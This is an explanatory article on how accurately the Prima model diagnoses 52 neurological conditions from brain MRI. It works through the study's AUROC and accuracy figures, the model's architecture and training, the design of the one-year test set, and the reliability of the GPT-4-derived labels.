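# How accurately Prima diagnoses neurological conditions from brain MRI

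## The Prima study and the measures it reports

Prima is an artificial intelligence model that scores magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scans of the brain for 52 diagnoses and findings. These include tumours, strokes, infections and malformations present at birth, as well as signs that are not diseases in themselves, such as a shift of the brain's midline or an opening in the skull from earlier surgery. For each diagnosis or finding, the model outputs a number between 0 and 1, and a higher number means stronger evidence that it is present. The model also ranks how urgently a radiologist should look at the scan and suggests which specialist the patient should see.

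Researchers at the University of Michigan built Prima from their own hospital archive. *Learning neuroimaging models from health system-scale data* (Lyu, Harake and colleagues, 2025) describes how they collected 221,147 brain MRI examinations, each with a report by a radiologist (a doctor who specialises in reading medical images). The senior author is Todd Hollon, a neurosurgeon whose laboratory applies machine learning to neurosurgery. The co-first authors are Yiwei Lyu, a doctoral student in computer science, and Samir Harake, a data scientist in Hollon's laboratory, according to the university's announcement, *An AI model that can read and diagnose a brain MRI* (Fromson). Vikas Gulani, who chairs the radiology department, is a co-author.

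Prima is a vision language model, meaning that it learned from images and text together. Its diagnostic output is the fixed list of scores. Hollon has described Prima as "ChatGPT for medical imaging", but the comparison can mislead because Prima does not hold a conversation or write a report. Lyu and colleagues name automated reports, open-ended diagnosis and answering questions about an image as future work.

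The study has appeared three times under the same title. Lyu, Harake and colleagues (2025) posted a first preprint, a manuscript made public before journal publication, on Research Square on 7 February 2025. They posted a second preprint on 23 September 2025 and revised it on 16 December. *Nature Biomedical Engineering* published *Learning neuroimaging models from health system-scale data* (2026) on 6 February 2026.

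In February 2025 the team called its main test "prospective", which usually suggests that researchers enrolled patients and followed them forward in time. In the methods of the later preprint, they called it "offline", which fits better because they used only scans and records that ordinary care had already produced. The main result also rose from 90.1%, based on the scan alone, to 92.0% in the later preprint, for which the researchers also tried giving the model each patient's clinical history and the reason for the scan. That addition probably explains the rise, because Prima still scored 90.1% in the later preprint's scan-only comparisons. The Michigan group has since moved on to models that take in computed tomography (CT) as well as MRI. *Health system learning enables generalist neuroimaging models* introduces NeuroVFM, and *A frontier machine intelligence for human neuroimaging* (2026)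 describes Neuro-VL.

### From the scanner to the report

Radiologists call one patient's complete MRI examination a study. A study consists of several sequences, each a series of images made with one group of scanner settings, which determine which tissues look bright and which look dark. On a T1 sequence, the fluid in and around the brain is dark and the anatomy is easy to see. On a T2 sequence, fluid is bright, and so is swollen or damaged tissue. FLAIR is a variant of T2 that suppresses the signal from free fluid, so that a bright lesion next to a fluid-filled space stands out. Diffusion sequences show how freely water moves through tissue, and a fresh stroke appears as a region where it moves less. For many examinations, staff also inject a contrast agent containing gadolinium and repeat the T1 images, because many tumours and abscesses take up the agent and look bright.

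Lyu and colleagues report that the Michigan training collection holds 5.6 million sequences and 362 million image slices from more than 170,000 patients. An average study has about 25 sequences and 1,600 slices.

The radiologist describes these pictures in about a page of text. Lyu and colleagues reproduce one such report, on a 73-year-old man whose lung cancer had spread to his brain. It begins with the clinical history and the date of an earlier scan for comparison, then lists the technique: T1 images before and after contrast in several planes, T2, FLAIR and diffusion, on a 1.5-tesla magnet. Under "findings", the radiologist goes through the brain structure by structure. A patchy area takes up contrast and shows no sign of progression. The grooves and fluid spaces of the brain are somewhat wide, about as expected at the man's age, and the white matter has scattered bright spots. There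 is no bleeding, recent stroke or Chiari malformation (a condition in which part of the cerebellum sits too low, in the opening at the base of the skull). The report ends with an "impression", the radiologist's conclusions in three numbered lines: a stable metastasis in the cerebellum, age-appropriate loss of brain volume with changes from chronic small-vessel disease, and no acute haemorrhage, hydrocephalus or fluid collection around the brain.

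This man has several diagnoses on one scan, which is common. A test of Prima therefore needs 52 separate yes-or-no questions about every study, rather than one question about which disease the patient has. A reading can also depend on facts outside the images. In this report, the radiologist describes the white-matter spots as nonspecific and attributes them to small vessel disease because of the patient's age.

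Reading scans at this level of detail takes time, which keeps patients waiting. Lyu and colleagues report that the average time from scan to finished report at Michigan grew from about 18 hours in 2012 to more than 2.25 days in 2024. Prima takes less than three seconds per study on one graphics processor. That speed is useful only if its scores are good, which can be measured in several ways.

### Accuracy, sensitivity, specificity and AUROC

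Suppose 100 people have a brain MRI and 5 of them have a certain tumour. A model gives each scan a score. The five scans with the tumour score 0.90, 0.80, 0.60, 0.40 and 0.30. Of the 95 scans without it, 4 score 0.70, 16 score 0.35 and 75 score 0.10.

These scores are not yet a diagnosis. Somebody has to choose a threshold, and the model then flags every scan that scores above it. With the threshold at 0.50 the model flags seven scans. Three of them have the tumour and four do not, and two tumours go unnoticed. Four measures describe this result:

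- Sensitivity, or the true positive rate, is the share of scans with the condition that the model flags. Here it is 3 out of 5, or 60%.
- Specificity is the share of scans without the condition that the model leaves unflagged. Here it is 91 out of 95, or 96%. The remaining 4% is the false positive rate.
- Positive predictive value is the share of flagged scans that really have the condition. Here it is 3 out of 7, or 43%.
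- Accuracy is the share of all scans on which the model is right, whether by flagging or by not flagging. Here it is 3 plus 91 out of 100, or 94%.

Moving the threshold changes all four, though the scores stay exactly the same.

| Threshold | Tumours flagged (of 5) | False alarms (of 95) | Sensitivity | Specificity | Positive predictive value | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
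| 0.95 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 100% | undefined | 95% | 94.1% |
| 0.50 | 3 | 4 | 60% | 96% | 43% | 94% | 94.1% |
| 0.25 | 5 | 20 | 100% | 79% | 20% | 80% | 94.1% |

Of the three thresholds, accuracy is highest at 0.95, where the model flags nobody and misses every tumour, and lowest at 0.25, where it finds every tumour. This happens because tumours are rare. The correct answer is "no" in 95 of the 100 cases, so a model that always answers "no" is 95% accurate.

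The effect can be much larger with real diseases. Dandy-Walker malformation, a rare defect in the development of the cerebellum, occurs in 335 of the 221,147 studies in Prima's training collection, or about 0.15%. A program that labeled every one of those studies negative would be 99.85% accurate but would miss every case, so accuracy for a rare condition means little without the sensitivity.

The best threshold depends on how harmful a missed disease is compared with a false alarm. Lyu and colleagues regard sensitivity as the most important measure for a tool meant for screening and decision support, because they consider missing a diagnosis worse than predicting one in a healthy patient. On that view, the bottom row of the table might be acceptable even with 20 false alarms for 5 tumours, but a department already short of radiologists might find that too many.

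The last column of the table gives the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the same in every row. The curve plots sensitivity against the false positive rate as the threshold falls from the top of the scale to the bottom. The AUROC equals the chance that a randomly chosen scan with the condition scores higher than a randomly chosen scan without it, with ties counting as half.

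Counting pairs gives the number directly. Five scans with the tumour and 95 without it make 475 pairs, each containing one scan of each kind. The tumour scans with scores of 0.90 and 0.80 outrank all 95 of the others. Those with 0.60 and 0.40 each outrank 91, and the one with 0.30 outranks 75. The total is 447 pairs out of 475, which is 94.1%. The calculation uses no threshold, so choosing a convenient one can't improve the figure. A model that gave every scan the same score would get 50%, the same as guessing, however rare the disease, and a perfect ranking would get 100%.

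That makes AUROC a fair way to compare models, or conditions of very different frequency. It is less informative for a patient or a clinic, because you can't tell from an AUROC of 94.1% alone whether the model in use misses all five tumours or none.

### Two headline figures

The journal article, *Learning neuroimaging models from health system-scale data*, reports a mean AUROC of 92.0% over the 52 diagnoses as its main result. The researchers chose this as their primary measure. It averages the separate AUROCs for each diagnosis, so a rare malformation counts as much as a common finding like shrinkage of the brain in old age. If a diagnosis is picked at random, then one scan with it and one without, Prima gives the higher score to the scan with the diagnosis about 92 times in 100. The AUROCs for some individual conditions are well above or below the mean.

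The figure reported to the public is different. Fromson reports that Prima detected neurological conditions with "up to 97.5% accuracy", but does not explain how this was measured. The closest match in the preprint is a sensitivity of 97.53% on one public collection of scans of glioma, a type of brain tumour. "Up to" marks the figure as a best case, but readers can easily miss it. Iversen (2026), in the trade press report *AI model from University of Michigan reads brain MR scans in seconds*, kept "up to" but added that the accuracy held "across a broad range of neurological disorders". Readers would conclude that Prima is right about 97.5% of the time on most of the conditions it looks for, which neither the abstract nor the preprint supports.

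The 92.0% and the 97.5% therefore measure different things, and neither can be calculated from the other. In the table above, the same AUROC occurs with accuracies from 80% to 95% and sensitivities from 0% to 100%.

Prima's scores also can't be compared directly with doctors' accuracy. Lyu and colleagues mention a reported diagnostic accuracy of over 94% for expert neuroradiologists, citing earlier studies of reading errors and of disagreements between readers. Accuracy is the share of diagnoses that are correct, whereas Prima's 92.0% is an AUROC, which measures how well it ranks cases with a condition above those without it. Its 97.5% is a best result on one tumour type and does not measure performance across all 52 conditions.

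The team behind Prima tested it on about 29,400 MRI studies from one year in its own health system, compared it with other AI models, and broke the results down by patient group and type of scanner. It also tested Prima on public datasets from elsewhere and examined individual cases to see which parts of an image drove a score. The team describes this work as the first stage of a proposed certification pathway for medical AI, modelled on the training of doctors, in which a system must show baseline competence on standardised tests before moving on.

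## How Prima turns a brain scan into 52 diagnostic scores

Prima first compresses the images, then summarises each sequence, combines the summaries into one description of the whole study, and calculates the 52 scores from that description. Lyu and colleagues trained every stage on the same Michigan collection, UM-220K.

To assemble the dataset, the researchers searched the hospital's image archive for every MRI examination of the head, brain, eye sockets, face or neck completed by 30 May 2023. Of the 279,908 examinations found, they kept those that had a radiologist's report, at least two sequences and complete, readable files. This reduced the count to 223,406, then to 221,662 and finally to 221,147. The first step, apparently the requirement for a report, removed 56,502 examinations, almost all of the total loss. Prima learns by matching scans to reports, so it cannot learn from a scan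 without one.

The researchers did no further selection, so UM-220K contains whatever the scanners produced in ordinary care, including examinations for epilepsy or of the pituitary gland. Many earlier brain MRI models, by contrast, take only one kind of sequence, such as FLAIR for finding lesions or T1 for predicting dementia. About 40% of the studies in UM-220K show no significant abnormality.

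### Compressing the images

The main difficulty is the size of an MRI study. Prima's central parts are transformers, the kind of neural network behind current language models. A transformer takes a list of items, each represented by numbers, and repeatedly compares every item with all the others to update it with their information, so the number of comparisons grows with the square of the list's length. Cutting the images into cubes of 8 by 8 by 8 points could produce more than 32,000 items from a single sequence, and an average study has about 25 sequences.

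The researchers therefore used larger blocks and compressed them. They resized every image to 256 by 256 pixels, with slices at least 4 millimetres thick, and cut each sequence into blocks of 32 by 32 pixels, each 4 slices deep. On an image 24 centimetres across, a block covers about 3 by 3 centimetres and is at least 1.6 centimetres deep. A network called a vector-quantised variational autoencoder (VQ-VAE) reduces the 4,096 brightness values in each block to 256 numbers.

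The VQ-VAE learns to do this without any diagnoses. Its encoder turns a block into 256 numbers, a second step replaces them with the closest of 8,192 learned entries in a "codebook", and a decoder rebuilds the block from that entry. Training reduces the average difference between the original brightness values and the rebuilt ones. Lyu and colleagues chose a codebook because the same anatomy and the same kinds of lesion recur from patient to patient. After training, the decoder is no longer used, and the encoder's 256 numbers go to the next stage of Prima.

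Scanners record slices in different planes, for example from top to bottom or from side to side. During training, the researchers randomly shuffled the three axes of the blocks so that the encoder would represent the same anatomy similarly in every plane. This also made the rebuilt images more accurate.

Those rebuilt images look very close to the originals, but they may still be missing some diagnostic details. A lesion a few millimetres across fills only a small part of a block, so losing it would add little to the reconstruction error. None of the published experiments changes only the compression, so its effect on diagnostic accuracy is unknown.

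### From blocks to one description of the study

UM-220K comes to 3.2 billion blocks, or about 14,500 per study. Prima processes them at two levels.

After a filter removes the blocks that show only empty background, a sequence transformer with 15 layers processes each sequence separately. Each remaining block is represented by its 256 numbers plus 33 more that give its position and the plane of the slices. The transformer also receives the name of the sequence, such as "Ax_T2_FLAIR", because the same brightness can mean different things on different sequences. Its input also includes 20 "registers", which correspond to no part of the image. The registers start out the same for every scan and collect information from the blocks as the data passes through the layers. At the end, Prima keeps only the registers and converts them into 1,024 numbers that represent the whole sequence.

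A smaller study transformer, with 4 layers, takes these sequence summaries and the name of the examination, such as "MRI BRAIN WITH AND WITHOUT CONTRAST". It has 10 registers of its own, each of which ends up with 1,024 numbers. Joining them end to end gives an embedding, a list of 10,240 numbers that represents the study. Two scans with similar findings should have similar embeddings.

Splitting the work this way reduces computation. A single transformer that took in all 14,500 blocks at once would make about 210 million comparisons in each layer, while 25 sequences of 580 blocks need about 8.4 million. However, Prima never directly compares a block on the T2 sequence with the block from the same place on the diffusion sequence. It can compare them only through the two sequences' summaries of 1,024 numbers.

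Together the two transformers have 56.6 million adjustable parameters, which is small by the standards of current AI models.

### Learning from the reports

The transformers learn their settings from the radiologists' reports, but a full report makes a poor training target because much of it covers the scanning technique, normal structures or comparisons with an earlier scan. The researchers therefore had the language model GPT-3.5 shorten each report to a numbered list of the important findings, leaving out normal structures and words such as "stable" and "improved". For the man whose lung cancer had spread to his brain, the list should include the metastasis and the small-vessel disease but not the line that rules out haemorrhage. In a check on 100 studies, Lyu and colleagues found no significant difference between how well Prima matched scans to these summaries and how well it matched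 them to summaries written by human experts.

Another language model, GPT-2, which the researchers had first trained on radiology reports, turns each summary into an embedding. Prima then reduces the scan embedding and the summary embedding to vectors of 128 numbers each. It measures their similarity by the cosine of the angle between them, which ranges from −1 (opposite directions) to 1 (the same direction).

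Training uses a method called contrastive language-image pre-training (CLIP). The program takes a batch of k scans with their k summaries and adjusts the model so that each scan is more similar to its own summary than to the others. With s(i, j) for the similarity between scan i and summary j, the loss for the scans is:

L_scan = −(1/k) Σᵢ log [ exp(t · s(i, i)) / Σⱼ exp(t · s(i, j)) ]

The fraction is close to 1 when scan i fits its own summary much better than any other, and the loss is then close to 0. The number t, which the model also learns, controls how sharply the formula separates near matches. Suppose t is 10 and the batch has three summaries. If a scan has a similarity of 0.6 with its own summary and 0.2 and 0.1 with the others, the fraction is 0.98 and the scan adds about 0.02 to the sum. If the 0.6 and the 0.2 change places, the fraction falls to 0.02 and the scan adds about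 4.0. A matching loss, L_report, starts from each summary and compares it with all the scans. The two add up to the CLIP loss:

L_CLIP = L_scan + L_report

Normal scans have nearly identical summaries, so the model has little basis for matching each summary to its scan. The researchers therefore used abnormal studies four times as often as normal ones, which lowers the share of normal studies from 40% to about 14%. During training, they also left out random blocks and whole sequences, and sometimes replaced a sequence name with "unk", for unknown. This gives the model practice with incomplete studies.

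They added an objective that makes sequences of one patient resemble each other. Different sequences of the same head still show the same anatomy and often the same lesion. For each sequence, the program adds up its similarities (after exponentiation, as above) to the sequences from the same study, and divides by the total for all sequences in the batch. The negative logarithm of that fraction, averaged over the batch, is the patient loss. It has a small weight in the total:

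L_train = L_CLIP + 0.03 × L_patient

Prima reached the same accuracy in matching scans to reports at least five times faster with this objective than without it. Training the final model still took about 50 days on eight graphics processors. Lyu and colleagues don't report a diagnostic AUROC for a model that lacks only this objective, so the evidence for it is limited to training speed.

### Fifty-two separate scores

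Prima is trained on a list of diagnoses only in the last stage. In that stage, the researchers froze the transformers and trained a classifier head, a small three-layer network that takes the fixed embedding and outputs the diagnosis scores. They trained it on yes-or-no labels that GPT-4 had drawn from the reports, using a loss that gives extra weight to rare diagnoses.

Prima can give high scores to several diagnoses at once because the 52 scores do not have to add up to 1. Many image-recognition systems instead choose one category out of several, so a higher score for one category lowers the others. A child with a medulloblastoma, a tumour of the cerebellum, may also have enlarged ventricles because the tumour blocks the flow of fluid, and Prima can give both conditions high scores.

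The 52 scores are separate but not independent, because they all come from the same embedding and hidden layers. Lyu and colleagues tested how well the score for each diagnosis picked out scans with every other diagnosis. Scores overlapped for related findings, such as different brain tumours, or enlarged ventricles and the catheters that drain them. Some overlap is useful, because these findings occur together and a radiologist would often consider several related tumours before settling on one. But it also means that a high score for one tumour type can partly reflect signs it shares with another.

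The process so far is for MRI-only Prima. In the context-aware version, a language model extracts the patient's history and the reason for the scan from the radiology report, and another model turns that text into 1,536 numbers. The researchers joined these to the 10,240 numbers from the scan and trained a classifier head on the combined list. Prima's urgency and referral outputs come from additional heads on the scan embedding.

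### Which parts of the design matter

Lyu and colleagues ran ablations, experiments in which they removed or replaced parts of MRI-only Prima and remeasured its mean AUROC over the 52 diagnoses.

| Version | What changed | Mean AUROC | Points below full model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | Nothing | 90.11% | – |
| No sequence names | "unk" in place of every sequence name | 89.88% | 0.23 |
| No study description | No examination name for the study transformer | 89.33% | 0.78 |
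| Unsummarised reports | Training on the full reports | 87.54% | 2.57 |
| Flat transformer | One 15-layer transformer for all blocks of all sequences | 85.55% | 4.56 |
| Simple transformer | Flat transformer without names, patient objective or random omissions | 84.06% | 6.05 |
| 3D CNN | A convolutional network encodes each whole sequence | 79.36% | 10.75 |
| 2D CNN | A convolutional network encodes each slice | 74.85% | 15.26 |

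Withholding the sequence names lowers Prima's average performance across the 52 diagnoses by only 0.23 points. This is useful because hospitals label their sequences differently, and it suggests that Prima can usually tell the type of sequence from the images. The researchers appear to have withheld the names from a finished model without training a new one, so the result does not show that names are unnecessary during training. The small average drop could also, in principle, come from a 12-point drop on a single diagnosis.

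The experiment with unsummarised reports is easier to interpret because only the target text changed, so the 2.57 points are a fair estimate of what the summaries contribute. The model overfitted, meaning it improved on its training examples in ways that did not carry over to new scans. Lyu and colleagues attribute this to details such as a radiologist's choice of words, which help match a report to its scan but are irrelevant to the diagnosis.

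The flat transformer tests the two-level design. It receives the same compressed blocks and names in one long list, and it scores 4.56 points lower. This is good evidence that grouping the blocks by sequence helps, although the flat version also has fewer layers (15 against 19). The simple transformer scores another 1.49 points lower, but it drops several features at once, so the experiment cannot show which mattered.

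The largest gaps, 10.75 and 15.26 points, are the hardest to interpret because they combine the effects of design and network size. They separate the full model from the two versions that use a convolutional neural network (CNN), which slides small filters over an image to detect local patterns and was the standard tool for medical images before transformers. Both CNN versions had to process all the original images during training, and memory limits on the graphics processors kept these networks small. The full model avoided this problem because the researchers had compressed the blocks in advance and stored the results. Prima's design made better use of the available hardware, but a larger CNN might have come much closer to its score. Working slice by slice does not fully explain the lowest score, because existing models that take single slices did far better when the researchers gave them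 the same classifier head.

All eight figures come from the one-year test set. Lyu and colleagues write that they ran the ablations to optimise the design. If the results guided their choices, the full model's 90.11% may be slightly inflated, but the larger differences between designs are too big to be explained this way.

### Whether more data would help

The researchers also trained Prima on 10%, 20% and 50% of UM-220K (22,114, 44,228 and 110,578 studies) and compared the results with those from the full collection. AUROC on the one-year test set improved consistently as the training set grew. Lyu and colleagues graph this improvement but don't state the values for the smaller sets. They found no sign that performance was levelling off and conclude that it "will continue to improve" with more health system data and computing power.

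Four data points are weak support for a forecast, especially as the last step only doubles the data. The experiment also reduced the scans and reports for contrastive training at the same time as the labelled examples for the classifier head. With 10% of the data, the head would have had only about 33 cases of Dandy-Walker malformation to learn from. Some of the improvement may therefore come from having enough examples of rare conditions rather than from a better general representation of the brain.

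*Health system learning enables generalist neuroimaging models*, a later paper from the same laboratory, supports the forecast. It reports that NeuroVFM's AUROC rose by 7 to 10 points as the training data grew from 5% to 100% of a larger Michigan collection of CT and MRI scans, again without levelling off. That growth is a little over four doublings, so each doubling added about 2 points on average. The paper also reports that performance on a diagnosis rises roughly with the logarithm of the number of positive training examples, so going from 100 cases to 1,000 helps about as much as going from 1,000 to 10,000.

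Because of this relationship, further gains require many more scans. A hospital that collected every scan would need about 2.2 million studies to have ten times as many Dandy-Walker cases. The number of MRI examinations in Michigan's archive has doubled about every six years, so a collection of that size would probably have to come from many hospitals.

A better training method can bring a comparable gain much sooner than collecting more data. On MRI diagnoses from the same test year, NeuroVFM scored 3.87 points higher than Prima (95% confidence interval 3.53 to 4.21) when both models were frozen and paired with the same type of classifier. *Health system learning enables generalist neuroimaging models* attributes the difference to the training objective and model design, because both models learned from the same health system's scans. NeuroVFM also learned from CT scans and scans without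 reports, so the extra data may explain part of the difference. At about 2 points per doubling of the data, a gain of that size would otherwise take roughly two doublings, or about 12 years at the rate Michigan's archive has grown.

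## How the one-year test set was built and labelled

Most of the accuracy figures for Prima come from the one-year test set, which contains brain MRI studies from the Michigan health system between 1 June 2023 and 30 May 2024. Lyu and colleagues wanted to imitate the conditions under which a hospital would use Prima, so they did not select for clear or typical cases.

The researchers ran Prima on stored scans and compared its scores with the radiologists' reports. The radiologists had written these reports without seeing Prima's answers, which made the test fair in that respect. Because nobody used the scores to treat patients, the test cannot show whether doctors would work faster or make fewer mistakes with Prima's help.

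### Which scans the set includes

In the preprint, the researchers describe the test as including all patients "without exclusion". They left nobody out because of age or illness, but they applied the data criteria used for UM-220K, which had removed 21% of the examinations from that dataset, mostly for lack of a report. They do not report in the preprints what percentage of examinations the criteria removed from the test year.

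Scans without a report were excluded from the test because the report supplies the correct answer. Excluding them doesn't matter if they resemble the rest, but if many came from other hospitals, with other scanners and settings, the test set would be more uniform than the scans Prima would be used on in practice. Lyu and colleagues do not explain why so many examinations had no report.

Published counts of the studies in the test set differ slightly. Lyu and colleagues give 29,431 in the abstract of the journal article. The preprint gives 29,435 in its description of the test and 29,438 in a passage on computing speed. These figures differ by at most seven studies, or 0.02%, which is too little to affect any result. In the university's announcement, *An AI model that can read and diagnose a brain MRI in seconds*, Fromson writes of "more than 30,000" studies, probably because the preprint's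 abstract rounds the total up to "30K".

The preprint calls 29,435 the number of patients in one place and the number of MRI studies in another. "Studies" is almost certainly right, because the journal abstract also uses it and some patients have several scans in a year. The distinction matters because scans of the same patient are not independent evidence. If Prima recognises one patient's tumour on four successive scans, the test counts four successes, but the last three add little evidence. The true margins of error are therefore somewhat wider than those calculated from the number of studies alone.

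### The split by date

The researchers searched the archive for training scans on 31 May 2023, before any of the test scans existed, so no test scan could be in the training data. Splitting by date also tests Prima on whatever changed after its training data ended, such as new scanner software or new radiologists who word things differently. A hospital that installs a finished model would face the same kinds of changes. A random split would also keep individual studies apart, but it would spread old and new scanning methods evenly across the training and test sets.

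While training the classifier head, the researchers saved several versions and picked the best one for each diagnosis using a separate validation set rather than the test year. For the ablations, however, they used the test year itself.

The same laboratory has since tested another model, NeuroVFM, on more than 29,000 brain MRIs from the same dates, along with more than 21,000 head CT scans (Kondepudi, Rao and colleagues, 2025, *Health system learning achieves generalist neuroimaging models*). Each reuse makes a research group a little more likely to end up with designs that happen to suit this particular set. The effect is probably small for common conditions because there are so many scans.

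The test scans were taken later than the training scans, but they come from the same health system, with largely the same scanners and many of the same radiologists.

### Patients who may be in both sets

Lyu and colleagues divided the scans by date, not by patient. Neither preprint describes removing people from the test year if they already had a scan in UM-220K. Since UM-220K covers about two decades of patients in the same health system, many of them must have returned for another scan during the test year.

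UM-220K has 221,147 studies from more than 170,000 patients, so at most about 23% of its studies are repeat scans of patients already in the collection. The share of returning patients in the test year could well be higher, because by then the archive had 20 years of earlier patients. It should be higher still among patients with brain tumours, since doctors scan them regularly for years after treatment.

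Suppose a woman had surgery for a glioma in 2021 and has had a scan every four months since. Her scans up to May 2023 are in UM-220K, with "yes" labels for glioma, the opening in her skull and the cavity left by the surgery. Her next three scans are in the test set and show the same opening, cavity and fluid spaces. Prima could classify them correctly because they resemble her earlier scans, even if it had not learned much about gliomas in general. Its training may encourage this, because details that distinguish one patient from another help a model match each scan to its own report among many others.

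The test would count all three scans as successes, although her doctors already knew the diagnosis. A first diagnosis in a new patient is harder and more useful.

Such an effect might appear in one of the preprint's analyses. For each test study, Lyu and colleagues found the 20 training studies with the most similar embeddings. When the test study showed Dandy-Walker malformation, an average of 4.06 of those 20 showed it too, a share 134 times the malformation's rate in UM-220K as a whole. The researchers conclude that Prima's embeddings group scans by diagnosis. That may well be true, but people have this malformation for life, and some of the similar studies could be earlier scans of the same patients. Repeating the count without each patient's own earlier scans would show whether they raised the average.

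Even with the overlap, the results could apply if Michigan used Prima on its own patients, because many of them would also be returning patients and the model would have the same advantage on them. Another hospital could not expect the same accuracy, because Prima was not trained on its patients' scans. A separate AUROC for people with no scan in UM-220K would show how much this matters, but the preprints do not report one.

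### The sample size calculation

Lyu and colleagues calculated that the test needed at least 22,338 studies, and they had about 7,100 more than that. They calculated this minimum for the simpler task of telling normal scans from abnormal ones, not for the 52 diagnoses. Their reference value came from a 2021 paper by Romane Gauriau and colleagues, whose model for triaging brain MRI scans had an AUROC of 0.78 (95% confidence interval 0.75 to 0.80).

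The standard formula for a trial that compares two groups reproduces the number:

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂ − d)²

Here n is the number of studies in each group, p₁ and p₂ are the expected success rates of the new and old methods, and d is the margin by which the new method should be better. The values z₁ = 2.326 and z₂ = 1.282 correspond to a 1% risk of a false positive and a 90% chance of detecting a real difference. Lyu and colleagues set both success rates to 0.78 and the margin to 0.02. This gives 13.017 × 0.3432 / 0.0004, or 11,169 studies per group and 22,338 for two groups.

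The formula fits this test poorly. There was only one group, because Prima scored every scan and the researchers did not run the older model on them. An AUROC is also not a success rate per patient, and its precision depends on the numbers of scans with and without the condition. The inputs also contradict each other, because if both methods really perform at 0.78, no number of scans can show that one is better by more than 2 points. The same calculation would suit a trial testing whether Prima is at most 2 points worse than the older model.

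The test set's 29,435 studies would be enough to measure precisely how well Prima tells normal from abnormal scans. But the primary measure is the mean AUROC over 52 diagnoses, and the precision for each diagnosis depends on its number of positive cases. If Dandy-Walker malformation were as frequent in the test year as in UM-220K, the set would contain only about 45 scans with it. Exceeding the minimum of 22,338 studies therefore does little to show that the results for rarer conditions are precise.

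### From reports to labels

Each study needs 52 correct answers, which makes about 1.5 million for the test year and 11.5 million for UM-220K. Software produced all of them from the radiologists' reports in two steps.

A keyword search first picks out the reports that might mention a given diagnosis. In the preprint's example, a report must contain both "subdural" and "hemat" to be picked out for subdural haematoma, a collection of blood under the outermost membrane around the brain. GPT-4 then receives the report, the keywords and the name of the diagnosis, and answers "yes" or "no". Reports that fail the keyword search presumably count as "no".

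The second step is necessary because radiologists often mention a condition only to rule it out. A keyword search alone would give the 73-year-old man with lung cancer a "yes" for Chiari malformation, because the word "Chiari" appears in his report, in a sentence stating that there is no evidence of it.

The first step, a keyword search, can also miss diagnoses. A radiologist might write "subdural hemorrhage" or the abbreviation "SDH", and neither contains "hemat". Unless the full keyword list covers such variants, the study is labelled "no" and its report is not passed to GPT-4.

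Errors in these labels also affect the tests of Prima's other outputs, because the researchers took each patient's correct urgency and referral from a fixed table of diagnoses. In that table, a subdural haematoma is high priority and an arachnoid cyst (a fluid-filled sac in the membranes around the brain) is lower priority, so a wrong diagnosis label can also make the urgency label wrong.

### The check against an expert

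To check the labels, the researchers compared GPT-4's answers with those of one neuroradiology expert, their co-author Anna-Katharina Meissner, on 100 reports for each of five diagnoses.

| Diagnosis | Both "yes" | Only GPT-4 "yes" | Only expert "yes" | Both "no" | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acute ischaemic stroke | 47 | 5 | 1 | 47 | 94% |
| Brain abscess | 30 | 2 | 2 | 66 | 96% |
| Arachnoid cyst | 66 | 0 | 7 | 27 | 93% |
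| Meningioma | 79 | 2 | 5 | 14 | 93% |
| Chiari malformation | 23 | 6 | 0 | 71 | 94% |

Only the Chiari panel in the preprint has labelled axes, with the expert's answers in the rows and GPT-4's in the columns. The table above is based on the assumption that the other four panels have the same layout. If their axes are reversed, the values in the two middle columns would swap for those four diagnoses, but the agreement would stay the same.

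Lyu and colleagues summarise the result as an accuracy of 94.0 ± 1.1%, where 1.1 is the spread of the five percentages around their mean, not a margin of error. The uncertainty for a single diagnosis is larger. With 94 agreements in 100 reports, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 88% to 97%.

Like accuracy, an agreement figure of 94% can hide a high error rate among the positive labels. For Chiari malformation, GPT-4 found all 23 cases that the expert found, but it also answered "yes" for six reports that the expert considered negative, so 6 of its 29 "yes" labels (21%) were wrong.

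The preprint does not explain how the researchers chose the 100 reports, so it is unclear whether one in five is also the rate in the test year. The reports can't be a random sample of all scans, since the expert found a meningioma in 84 of 100. If they were a random sample of the reports that passed the keyword search, the 21% should apply to the real Chiari labels too, but the check could not have caught any case that the keyword search missed.

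The preprint calls GPT-4's performance "comparable to expert human annotators". Comparing GPT-4 with one expert is not enough to establish that, because nobody measured how often two experts would agree on the same reports. Some of the 30 disagreements may come from unclear reports, on which experts would also differ.

The other 47 diagnoses had no published check. The five checked diagnoses came from five categories (structural, cystic, infectious, ischaemic and adult tumour), so the check included no childhood tumours, bleeding or injuries. Kondepudi and colleagues cite the Prima paper for a "validated" labelling strategy, but they use a different language model, GPT-4.1-mini, to label 74 MRI and 82 CT diagnoses.

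### Agreement with the report

Even perfect labels would only reproduce what the radiologist wrote, so the main test measures how well Prima's scores agree with the reports. It uses no biopsy results, follow-up or second reading of the images. Lyu and colleagues call GPT-4's answers a "silver standard" and the expert's a "gold standard". Comparing the two shows how well GPT-4 classified the reports, but it cannot reveal mistakes in the reports themselves.

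If a radiologist overlooks a small aneurysm (a bulge in an artery) and Prima gives it a high score, that score counts as an error. If the radiologist and Prima both mistake a lymphoma for a glioma, Prima's answer counts as correct. Radiologists may also leave out a harmless finding because it is unrelated to the reason for the scan, and the scan is then labelled "no" for something that is visible in the images.

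The reports are still a good standard for many patients. A radiologist sees the complete study, often alongside earlier scans, and knows the patient's history, which sometimes includes a biopsy result. The report on the 73-year-old man opens by stating that his lung cancer has spread to his brain, so the label for metastasis is based on more than the new images.

The same fact makes the results of context-aware Prima harder to interpret. Its clinical context comes from the radiology report, which also supplied the labels, although the preprint's main text says the context comes from the patient's medical record. For the man with lung cancer, the input would include the words "brain mets", and the correct answer for brain metastasis is "yes". Radiologists have such information too, so using it is fair. But it makes a known disease much easier to identify, and part of the gain from 90.1% to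 92.0% may come from reading the diagnosis in the history.

### How label errors change the measured accuracy

Random label errors make a model look worse than it is. Let *a* be the share of "yes" labels that are wrong and *b* the share of "no" labels that are wrong. If the errors have nothing to do with how easy a scan is to judge, then:

measured AUROC = 50% + (1 − a − b) × (true AUROC − 50%)

With the Chiari figures, *a* is 21% and *b* is 0. A model with a true AUROC of 95% would then have a measured AUROC of 85.7%, and a perfect model would score at most 89.7%.

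Prima's mean over the 52 diagnoses is 92.0%, higher than that ceiling, so random errors as frequent as those in the Chiari check can't be typical of the labels. Either most labels are more accurate than the Chiari ones, or the errors follow a pattern that Prima has learned.

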